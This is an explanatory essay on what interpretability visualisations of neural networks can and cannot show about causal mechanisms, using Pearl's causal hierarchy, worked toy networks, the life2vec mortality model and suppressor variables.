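# What model visualisations can and cannot establish about causal mechanisms

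## What is plotted when a model is visualised

Model visualisation means drawing pictures of what a trained machine-learning model has learned, or of what it computes while it processes an input. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of these numbers, and nobody can understand them just by reading them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what models learn and why they behave as they do, therefore turn some of the numbers into pictures.

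Visualisation predates the current generation of models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Elman in 1991 that traced the path of a small network's internal state as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus developed ways to picture the filters inside AlexNet, an image classifier. They found that early layers detected edges, while deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns. Other researchers soon inspected language networks by hand and found single neurons whose activity tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

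What such a picture can establish depends on what went into it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that before inferring anything about how a model works, researchers should ask how much of the interpretation comes from the way they took the measurement. They put this ahead of their other principles for the field.

### Layers, activations and representations

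A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the products in various combinations and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as a₀ = x, each later list as aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where fₗ stands for everything that layer l does, and the last list as the output y. For an image classifier, x would hold the brightness of every pixel and y a score for every category.

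An activation is a number that a model computes internally while it processes an input. After training, activations vary from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed. Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a computer program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. In this comparison, each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones. A copy of the memory at one moment would show which values it held, but not which operation the program would perform on them next.

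A representation is the vector (an ordered list) of activations that stands for all or part of an input at some point in the model. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own vector at every layer, often with thousands of entries. The word "bank" has different representations at different layers and in different sentences, so anyone who plots it has to choose a layer and a set of sentences. An embedding is a learned vector that stands for a word, an image or some other item. In language models, the term refers especially to the vectors that enter the first layer.

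Some philosophers set stricter conditions for what counts as a representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three from Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible to alter the activations so that the model predictably mistakes an input for one that has the property. A plot of activations is evidence only about the first condition. Testing the other two requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the model.

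A small invented example makes the vocabulary concrete. Suppose a network represents three words with three numbers each:

- cat: (3, 2, 0)
- dog: (2, 3, 0)
- car: (0, 1, 3)

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two such vectors are. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For "cat" and "dog", the products add up to 12 and each vector has length √13, so the similarity is 12/13, or 0.92. For "cat" and "car" it is 0.18, and for "dog" and "car" 0.26. Any reasonable drawing of these vectors would place "cat" and "dog" close together and "car" farther away.

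Suppose two networks, A and B, share these vectors and differ only in their final layer. Network A outputs the third number, which gives 0 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 3 for "car". Network B outputs the first number minus the second, which gives 1 for "cat" and −1 for both "dog" and "car". The drawing is the same for both networks because it leaves out the final-layer weights, which are the only difference between them. Joshi and colleagues compare this sort of situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

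### What goes into each kind of picture

Common visualisations differ in what they are calculated from, and most importantly in whether the calculation uses any of the model's weights directly. Every activation depends on the weights in earlier layers, so every visualisation of a model depends on its weights at least indirectly. The table lists what else each one is calculated from.

| Picture | Computed from | Weights in the calculation |
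|---|---|---|
| Flattened map | Activations for many inputs | None beyond those behind the activations |
| Probe plot | Activations, plus labels that researchers supply | None beyond those behind the activations |
| Top-activating examples | One unit's activations and a search through a collection of inputs | None beyond those behind the activations |
| Synthetic image for a unit | One unit's activation and a search for an input that raises it | Usually those between the input and the unit |
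| Heat map over an input | The output for one input, often with its gradient | With gradients, those between the input and the output |

A flattened map is a two-dimensional plot of activation vectors, which have many more dimensions. Each dot represents one input. The

 procedure that positions the dots preserves some relations between the vectors and loses others. Researchers often colour the dots by category afterwards. The colours normally do not affect where the dots are placed, so a group of dots of one colour results from the activations and the positioning procedure.

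Labels have a larger role in a probe plot because researchers use them to train the probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. The common linear form computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are fitted to the labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. The plot may show the probe's accuracy at each layer, or each example's position along the direction the probe has found.

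The W in that formula belongs to the probe, not the model, so a clean separation in such a plot shows what a second, specially built classifier can do with the model's activations. In the example above, a probe could use the third number to separate "car" from the animals perfectly in both networks, although network B's output does not depend on that number. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information that no later computation accesses, such as leftovers from earlier processing.

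Other pictures show a single unit, which may be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in an image), or a learned feature that researchers treat like a neuron. Researchers began using learned features because, as Barez and colleagues report, individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be nonzero for any given input. Researchers treat each entry in this list as a feature and name it by looking at the inputs for which it is large.

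The simplest visualisation of a unit is a gallery of top-activating examples. Researchers run the model on a large collection of images or texts, rank them by the unit's activation and display those at the top. The gallery can only show examples from that collection.

A synthetic image removes that limit. The search typically starts from noise and uses a gradient, which records how much the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The procedure shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. The gradient passes through all the layers between the image and the unit, so the weights in those layers help to shape the result, while weights after the unit have no influence on it. The picture therefore concerns what makes the unit active, not how its activity affects the rest of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic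 Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as two different things to explain.

A heat map colours each pixel or word of one input by a score for how much it matters to the model's output. Many heat maps take the score from the gradient of the output with respect to the input. A program computes this gradient by working backwards from the output and combining the sensitivities of all the layers, so the score depends on the weights of the whole network. Of the common pictures, this kind arguably best reflects how the model uses its numbers. If the three numbers in the example are treated as the input, the gradient of A's output is (0, 0, 1) and that of B's output is (1, −1, 0), so a heat map would distinguish the two networks, which the flattened map could not.

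A gradient-based heat map reduces everything that happens between input and output to one score per pixel. Barez and colleagues note that such maps do not reveal how the model represents the pixels in its activations or uses them across layers. They also report that some heat-map methods have turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters, so a map may depend little on the weights even when they appear in its formula. Other methods do not use gradients. They alter parts of the input and score each part by how the output changes, without examining the model's internals.

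Heat maps and pictures of units also differ in scope. Sharkey and colleagues associate heat-map methods with the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and place the synthetic images among early attempts to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. A heat map for one photograph of a dog is evidence about the model's decision on that photograph. A gallery for one unit spans thousands of inputs, but it shows only one part of the network and doesn't explain any particular decision.

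### Mechanisms

Researchers make many of these pictures hoping to find a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and the causal steps by which they produce its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes three widely cited definitions, all of which involve parts that act or interact to produce something. One of them, from Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses this definition as background for work on neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a demanding requirement that explanations of this kind give a continuous chain from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps".

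One of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, for example, continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C, because C followed B the first time. Barez and colleagues describe how a small two-layer model does this with two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. At every position, a head in the first layer writes some information about the previous token, so the position of C carries information about B. When the model reaches the second B, a head in the second layer gives most weight to positions that carry this information. The position of C is one of them, so the model predicts C. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

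A mechanistic explanation identifies parts and what each contributes to the next step. Researchers often draw it as a circuit, a diagram whose nodes are components or features and whose arrows show how information flows between them. A plot of activations at the position of token C might well reveal a trace of token B, but not that a later head acts on that trace. Olah makes the same point with the line of code y = x + 5. A reader who does not know what x and y are cannot understand the line, and x and y in turn get their meaning from the operations that use them.

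To find out which parts matter, researchers change something inside the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the output then changes, the component affected it under the test conditions. Activation patching replaces a component's activations during one run with values recorded on another input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. The effect is the difference in some measure of the output between the normal run and the altered one.

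Both are easy to follow in the three-word example. Setting the third number to zero for "car" reduces network A's output from 3 to 0 and leaves network B's at −1. Running "cat" through B with the second number patched in from "dog" lowers the output from 1 to 0. With so few weights, the formula already gives these results, but in a model with billions of weights, running the experiment is often the practical way to learn what a component does.

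People use visualisations of models to ask both how a model reaches its predictions and what causes what in the world its training data came from. A hospital with a model that predicts which patients will return within a month may want to know which entries in the records drive the prediction, and by what steps. It may also want to know what makes patients ill again, which depends on their bodies, homes and treatments. A complete account of the model's mechanism would explain the prediction but could still leave the cause of the illness unknown. Hu and colleagues observe that a model may use computations that differ from the processes that generated its training data. They therefore treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, to be tested with evidence from outside the model.

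## Association, intervention and counterfactual claims

An activation may correlate with an output without affecting it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such relations into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Researchers call this Pearl's causal hierarchy, or the ladder of causation. It applies to any causal system, including a neural network. Most model visualisations provide evidence only of association, the lowest level.

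### The three levels

Questions of association concern what an observer can expect to see. The basic expression is p(y | h), the probability of output y given that activation h has a certain value. Researchers estimate it by running the model on many inputs without intervening on it, recording h and y each time, and counting how often each output occurs with each value of h.

Questions of intervention concern what happens when somebody changes something. The expression p(y | do(h := v)) is the probability of y when a researcher sets h to the value v and lets the rest of the model run as usual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the operation as replacing the rule that normally produces h with the constant v. Whatever used to influence h no longer does, so any difference in y between two chosen values of h must come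 from h.

A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. For an input x₀ that the model has already processed, y(x₀; h := v) is the output it would have produced if h had been v instead. We ask about an intervention when we ask whether aspirin will cure a headache, and about a counterfactual when we ask whether aspirin cured yesterday's headache.

Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish the first two levels with a pair of dice. Someone rolls both and reports only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be 0. If the person instead writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6. We can infer the difference from an observed sum of 2, but setting the sum to 2 doesn't affect the difference, because the two are related only through the dice, which are a confounder.

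The levels can even point in opposite directions. In an invented population from the same work, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have. The three levels then give these answers:

- **Association:** 74% of patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who do not.
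- **Intervention:** 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if nobody did.
- **Counterfactual:** of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have survived had they taken it.

The drug looks beneficial in the records because the doctors give it to the people it helps. Giving it to everyone would be disastrous. No experiment could measure the 2% directly, since nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it only because they had written the population's rules themselves.

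### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, generalises these examples. For almost every system of causal rules, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, since every system has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Even infinitely many observations could not distinguish the two.

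Experiments can also leave counterfactual claims unsettled. Suppose a randomised trial finds a 50% survival rate both with and without a treatment. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may save the half who would otherwise have died and kill the half who would otherwise have survived. Both possibilities fit the trial's results. If a treated patient died, the first possibility implies that the patient would have died anyway, while the second implies that the treatment was fatal.

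Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but moving up from one level to the next requires something besides the data, usually an assumption. If researchers know which variables can directly affect which others, and that there are no hidden confounders, they can compute the effect of any intervention from observations alone. Such assumptions can be hard to check. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that no statistical test, even an experimental one, could verify any condition strong enough to settle all counterfactual questions from experimental data.

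### Two networks with the same picture

The smallest useful example needs two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Networks A and B both copy them into two activations, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Network A then outputs h₁, and network B outputs h₂. The table shows every possible case and what happens when a researcher sets h₂ to 0.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A's output | B's output | A's output with h₂ := 0 | B's output with h₂ := 0 |
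|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the available data, so that only the first two rows occur. Both networks then have the same activations and outputs on every input, so any plot of the activations is identical for A and B, whichever plotting method is used. Intervening to set h₂ to 0 distinguishes the networks, because it leaves A's output unchanged but changes B's output from 1 to 0 wherever it was 1.

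Perfect agreement between two inputs is rare in practice, so let x₁ and x₂ agree in 90% of cases, with 0 and 1 equally common for each. Out of 1,000 inputs, 450 are (1, 1), 450 are (0, 0), 50 are (1, 0) and 50 are (0, 1). In network A, h₂ now matches the output 900 times, so it predicts the output with 90% accuracy. Its correlation with the output is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, divided by the product of their standard deviations. This gives (0.45 − 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8, which would count as strong in many fields.

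Yet h₂ has no effect on A's output. In the notation above, p(y = 1 | h₂ = 1) is 0.9 and p(y = 1 | h₂ = 0) is 0.1, but p(y = 1 | do(h₂ := 1)) and p(y = 1 | do(h₂ := 0)) are both 0.5. A chart of h₂ against A's output would show a strong association, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that A relies on h₂.

In this second version, a careful observer could avoid the mistake without intervening. A's output always matches h₁, and the data include all four combinations of h₁ and h₂. If the observer also knows that the output depends only on h₁ and h₂, they can work out the whole rule from the data. This assumption bridges two levels, but it rarely helps with a real network, whose layers have thousands of activations and whose data contain only a tiny share of the possible combinations.

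Image classifiers can behave like A and B. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits each, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. A network could therefore get the right answer from either the shapes or the hue. The trained networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as the hue-based labels did.

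Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error that remains. Suppose two candidate models both fit the observations but disagree on a fraction d of the possible interventions. Any prediction must be wrong for at least one candidate wherever they disagree, so the two error rates add up to at least d, and at least one of them is d/2 or more. More observations don't lower this limit unless they include the combinations on which the candidates differ. Edits to the images supply those combinations, and Khanzadeh and colleagues needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was reading, provided that the correct account was among the initial candidates.

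### Refusal at each level

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show which claims each level supports. Here h is the representation at some layer, and y records whether the model refuses.

At the level of association, researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refuses, and find that h predicts refusal, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). This result justifies saying that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might, for instance, detect some other property of the prompt that affects both h and the refusal. h would then be in the same position as h₂ in network A.

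At the level of intervention, researchers replace a layer's activation h with a chosen value v and compare the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := v)), with the usual rate. If the rate changes, they can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network might have the same effect, or that the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak.

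The counterfactual question is which change to h would have made the model refuse on a particular prompt where a jailbreak worked. A correct answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a model of how the variables interact.

If a model's output involves no randomness, researchers can easily answer a specific version of the counterfactual question by running the same prompt again with h set to v and changing nothing else. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, however, so a counterfactual about one particular reply has to hold that randomness fixed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) provides a method for this. It treats the model as if it added a random number to each candidate word's score and picked the word with the highest total, which is known as the Gumbel-max trick. The method infers random numbers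 that fit the original text, then reuses them after the intervention.

Suppose the first word of a reply determines whether the model complies or refuses, and that setting h to v lowers the probability of compliance from 60% to 30%, averaged over fresh random draws. Now consider a run in which the model complied. Under the Gumbel-max procedure, the intervention can turn compliance into refusal but never the reverse, so half of the runs that complied would have switched, which gives this run a 50% chance of refusal.

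Another program might list the two options from most to least probable and draw one random number between 0 and 1. Before the intervention, compliance comes first and takes the range from 0 to 0.6. Afterwards, refusal comes first and takes the range from 0 to 0.7, so every run that complied would have refused under the intervention. Both programs have the same probabilities with and without the intervention, but the chance that a run that complied would have refused is 50% in the earlier program and 100% in this one, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

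### Methods and the claims they support

Joshi and colleagues apply the same test to three methods that researchers commonly use to look inside language models.

| Method | Claim that researchers would like to make | Level of the evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Its features correspond to a unique set of concepts | Association | The features rebuild the activations well while few of them are active |
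| Automatic description of a feature | The feature corresponds to the concept in the description | Association | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key step in producing the behaviour | Intervention | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

They also ran a pilot study of how interpretability papers word their findings, covering 186 claims in 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims with a valid score, the wording could suggest a higher level of causal claim than the method supported. In 12.4%, the wording was two levels too high, as when a paper reports that a probe can read out a property and concludes that the model "encodes" it.

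These figures need some caution because language models did the classifying, and different models agreed only moderately. The study also counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word loosely to mean that something is decodable. When Joshi and colleagues set aside the cases that rested only on such conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. The study measures how readers could understand the wording and provides little evidence about whether the underlying findings are correct.

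### Estimands and identifiability

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by stating their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. A reasonable estimand for whether a network uses h₂ is the average change in output when h₂ is set to 0, or E[y | do(h₂ := 0)] − E[y], where E stands for the average. On data where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and both values are equally common, this is 0 for network A and −0.5 for network B. The accuracy with which h₂ predicts the output is a different estimand, and it is 100% for both networks.

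An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely, or up to a stated set of equivalents. In this example, observations identify the accuracy but not the effect, because A and B fit all the observations and have different effects. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces statistical uncertainty, but it does not make an unidentifiable estimand identifiable. That requires a different kind of evidence or an assumption. If A and B are the only candidates, one run on the input (1, 1) with h₂ set to 0 is enough to identify the effect.

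Evidence sometimes settles only part of a question. For example, an autoencoder might compress activations into two numbers and then rebuild the activations from them. If the two numbers were mixed in any reversible way and the mixing were undone just before the rebuilding step, the result would be the same. Good reconstruction therefore cannot establish that one number represents speech and the other music, even if the pair together carries information about both. Requiring that few numbers be active at a time, as in a sparse autoencoder, favours some solutions over others but does not by itself guarantee a unique one.

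The results of an intervention can also be consistent with several explanations, so experimental papers need to state their assumptions too. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call for this to become standard practice, as it is in econometrics. None of the ten prominent papers they examined had a section on the assumptions under which its causal claims are identifiable, though six discussed some of them. They also found no such section in a further audit of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details and would have missed anything in the main text.

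### When the wiring is known

Neural networks may seem exempt from these problems because their developers have every weight, whereas a doctor cannot look up the equations that govern a patient's body. Bareinboim and colleagues agree that anyone who knows all the rules of a system can compute the answer to any question at any of the three levels, without inferring one level from another.

A plot of activations omits the weights, which a reader could use to predict the effect of an intervention. Anyone who can read whether the model computes y = h₁ or y = h₂ knows what setting h₂ to 0 will do to y. With only the plot, a reader is in much the same position as a doctor trying to identify causes from patient records without a trial.

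Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over doctors because they know the model's wiring and can intervene on it easily and exactly. They can repeat an experiment such as activation patching for thousands of activations without harming anyone, so they have less excuse for drawing causal conclusions from a plot alone.

A model's weights and architecture determine what happens when a researcher changes particular activations, but people usually ask about concepts, such as refusal or honesty. The weights contain no label showing which combination of activations corresponds to refusal, so researchers have to propose one and test it. If the combination they choose also carries information about politeness, even an exact intervention will measure the effect of changing refusal and politeness together.

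## What a model relies on and what causes outcomes in the world

A picture of a model can seem to show both that the model's output depends on a factor and that the factor affects the outcome in reality, but either can be true without the other. A model that predicts early deaths may depend on income only because income is correlated with people's health, and a real cause of early death may have no effect on the model's output because nobody recorded it.

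*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates what a model relies on from what causes outcomes by giving every variable two versions: the true characteristic of a person and the number that enters the model. The two are normally equal, but a researcher can change the number without changing the person. This shows what the model does with the number, even if nobody knows how the true characteristics affect one another, but it cannot reveal those effects because the person stays the same.

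### life2vec and its maps

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish national registers. The registers cover the country's roughly six million residents and include their jobs, pay, benefits, places of residence and hospital contacts. The researchers used records from 2008 to 2015 and turned each one into a short sentence of tokens. One record in their illustration has tokens for banking, the town of Køge, a high income and a managerial job. The model represents each of the 2,043 tokens, which the researchers call concepts, as a vector of 280 numbers.

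In the first stage of training, the model learned to fill in hidden tokens and to detect when events within a life had been swapped. In the second, it learned to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016.

life2vec scored 0.41 on this task. The measure is a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between predictions and outcomes when both are coded as 0 or 1. Perfect predictions score 1, random guesses score about 0, and predictions that are always wrong score −1. Plain accuracy would be misleading because few people of this age die. If 2% did, predicting survival for everyone would be right 98% of the time, but its Matthews score would count as 0. The researchers also corrected the measure for people whose fate they did not know, such as emigrants. An older type of sequence network scored 0.37, and a simple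 model that used only age and sex scored 0.06. life2vec is therefore the best predictor of the group, though far from a perfect one.

Savcisens and colleagues drew a flattened map of the 2,043 concepts. Diagnoses, jobs and industries mostly form separate groups, and the 100 income levels lie along a curve in order from lowest to highest. The model started with no information about the meaning or order of the income tokens. Flattening can create false patterns, but this order also exists in the original 280 dimensions, where the nearest neighbours of the 59th income level are the 58th and the 60th.

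This is strong evidence that the model learned a real regularity in the records, presumably because people with similar incomes have similar jobs, employers and homes. But it is not evidence about death. Everyone in the data was alive at the end of 2015, and the researchers kept the concept vectors fixed, apart from a few special tokens, during the second stage, when they trained the model to predict deaths. The map would therefore have looked the same without that training.

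In a second flattened map, each dot represents a person. The model combines each person's whole sequence of events into one vector of 280 numbers, the person-summary, and its last layers use this vector to calculate the chance of death. The dots run from people with a low predicted chance to people with a high one. We should expect some order like this because the model calculates its predictions from the same vectors that the map shows. The high-risk region contains mostly older people, but this alone does not show whether the model relies on their ages, their diagnoses or something else that changes with age.

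### Concept activation vectors

To find out what the predictions depend on, Savcisens and colleagues used a method from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that the researcher chooses, such as stripes in an image classifier's decision that a photograph shows a zebra. The method has five steps:

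1. Collect examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a comparison set of random pictures.
2. Record the model's activations for both sets at one layer, and train a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, the separating plane.
3. Take the direction at right angles to this plane, pointing towards the concept examples. This direction, v, is the concept activation vector.
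4. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the model's score for "zebra" rises when its activations move a very small distance along v. This rate is the directional derivative, and it equals the gradient of the score multiplied entry by entry with v and added up.
5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. This share is the concept's score.

Any two sets of pictures will yield some direction, even if the pictures have nothing to do with a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

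For life2vec, a concept is a group of people with something in common, such as a managerial job. According to the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, the researchers compared the person-summaries of 3,000 people in the group with those of 5,000 outside it. They trained 1,000 probes on resampled versions of these data, each of which gave a slightly different direction, and calculated the derivatives for 10,000 other people. For comparison, they repeated the procedure on randomly drawn groups.

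A score of 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the output for everyone, and a score of 0 means that it raises the output for no one. A score near 0 normally means that the step lowers the output for almost everyone, but it can also mean that the output does not change along v, because a derivative of zero is not positive.

The two versions of the life2vec paper differ on what values near zero mean. The published article describes them as "no effect", whereas Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) wrote in the preprint that they indicate "the opposite". The preprint's reading fits the definition better, and it also fits the results better, since being male scored 0.001 for survival and 0.999 for death. The supplement describes the score as an average of the derivatives rather than the share that are positive, but values so close to 0 and 1 fit a share much better.

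| Concept | Score for "survive" | Score for "die" |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Managerial position | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Mental or behavioural diagnosis | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Male | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Random groups | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.38 ± 0.12 |

### What the managerial finding supports

Savcisens and colleagues report that the managerial direction nudges the model towards "survive". The score of 0.80 is well outside the reported spread for random groups. The score for "die" is 0.32, which is inside it, so the evidence is weaker than the first number suggests. If we take the finding at face value, it supports two statements:

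- Along one direction, the person-summaries of managers tend to differ from those of other people.
- A very small step in this direction raises the model's survival score for about 80% of people, compared with 57% for a typical random direction.

The latter is a causal claim about the model, because the derivative describes what would happen to the output if somebody changed the activations slightly. The finding does not establish any of the following:

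- The model relies on job titles as such.
- Changing "clerk" to "manager" in someone's records would raise their predicted chance of survival.
- Becoming a manager helps people live longer.

Managers differ from other people in many ways, and the probe uses any difference that helps separate the groups, so job titles may not be what matters. Managers tend to earn more, for instance, so the managerial direction may partly be an income direction. Kim and colleagues saw this kind of overlap in an image classifier. When they ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which are common on business suits.

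Editing a record also differs from taking a tiny step in the space of person-summaries, because the edit could move the summary a long way and in another direction. This claim would be easy to test by changing the token and running the model again. In a related experiment, Savcisens and colleagues trained a new model without entries for job, industry, sector and labour-force status. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.38, which shows only that the employment records are useful for prediction.

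The claim about living longer has a more basic problem, because the concept score would be compatible with any mixture of three explanations. Education, family wealth and health in early life could be confounders, each making people both more likely to become managers and less likely to die young. Causation could also run from health to work, since an illness that eventually kills someone may make them lose a managerial job years earlier. And managerial work may itself protect people, perhaps through higher pay.

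What a model relies on can differ greatly from what causes outcomes in the world. In an invented population of 10,000, for example, half the people are in good health, and the job has no effect on anyone's risk of death.

| Health | Managers | Deaths among managers | Others | Deaths among others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 3,000 | 30 (1%) |
| Poor | 500 | 25 (5%) | 4,500 | 225 (5%) |
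| Everyone | 2,500 | 45 (1.8%) | 7,500 | 255 (3.4%) |

If a model is given only a person's job, its best predictions are a 1.8% risk for managers and 3.4% for everyone else. Changing the job entry from "other" to "manager" lowers the predicted risk by 1.6 percentage points, so the output depends on the job, but promoting all 7,500 non-managers would save nobody. If the records also included health, the best model would not use the job at all, even though nothing about the people would have changed. life2vec falls between these two cases because hospital contacts reveal part of a person's health.

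Confounding can also make a model fail on new data that lacks the association. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions a case much like the coloured digits, in which a watermark was associated with the right answer in a classifier's training images.

The life2vec papers include claims about both the model and people's lives. Savcisens and colleagues write that the person-summaries can show "which factors drive a certain prediction". This is a claim about the model, and the concept scores partly support it, though the flattened map alone would not. In the abstract, they also write of discovering "potential mechanisms that impact life outcomes" and of possible personalised interventions, which are claims about people's lives. The word "potential" matters because the article contains no causal test of the managerial finding.

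Savcisens and colleagues were clearer in the preprint's discussion, where they called such insights "a starting point for studies that focus on causality". They left this sentence out of the published discussion, but still proposed combining the model's output with "causality tools" to study how life affects health. That seems the right way to follow up the managerial finding.

### Inputs that help without being related to the outcome

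The job in the invented population was associated with death, but a model can also rely on an input that has no association with the outcome. Suppose the outcome s and unrelated noise n are each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The model receives x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n.

| s (outcome) | n (noise) | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
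| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model that uses only x₁ can be right 75% of the time, because x₁ determines the outcome when it is 2 or −2, and the model has to guess when it is 0. A model that uses only x₂ can't do better than 50%. A model that uses both can always be right by computing x₁ − x₂. The best model thus relies on x₂ to remove the noise from x₁, even though x₂ by itself contains no information about the outcome. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable.

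Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose the normal reading is 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 80. A reading of 140 is then high for a 40-year-old but normal for an 80-year-old, so a good model needs the patient's age as an input, even though old and young people get the disease equally often.

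The model's output in this example depends on the input x₂ but does not respond to the noise that x₂ measures, so it matters which of the two someone changes. In the top row of the table, changing only x₂ from 1 to −1 raises the output from 1 to 3. If the noise itself changes from 1 to −1, x₁ also falls from 2 to 0 and the output remains 1.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses how popular explanation methods treat suppressors when the noise in the two inputs is only partly shared. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂, and c the correlation between the two noise terms. The best weight on the suppressor, x₂, is −cσ₁/σ₂ times the weight on x₁. If c is 0.8 and σ₁ is three times σ₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude. A linear model's gradient is its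 weights, so a gradient heat map would show x₂ as more important than x₁, even though x₂ is unrelated to the outcome.

Most of the other methods they examined also give the suppressor some importance, including methods that shuffle an input's values and measure the loss of accuracy. An earlier experiment, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods did poorly on artificial data with suppressors. One method that passes measures how each input varies with the model's output. In the table, x₂ has a correlation of 0 with the output, x₁ − x₂, so it receives no importance.

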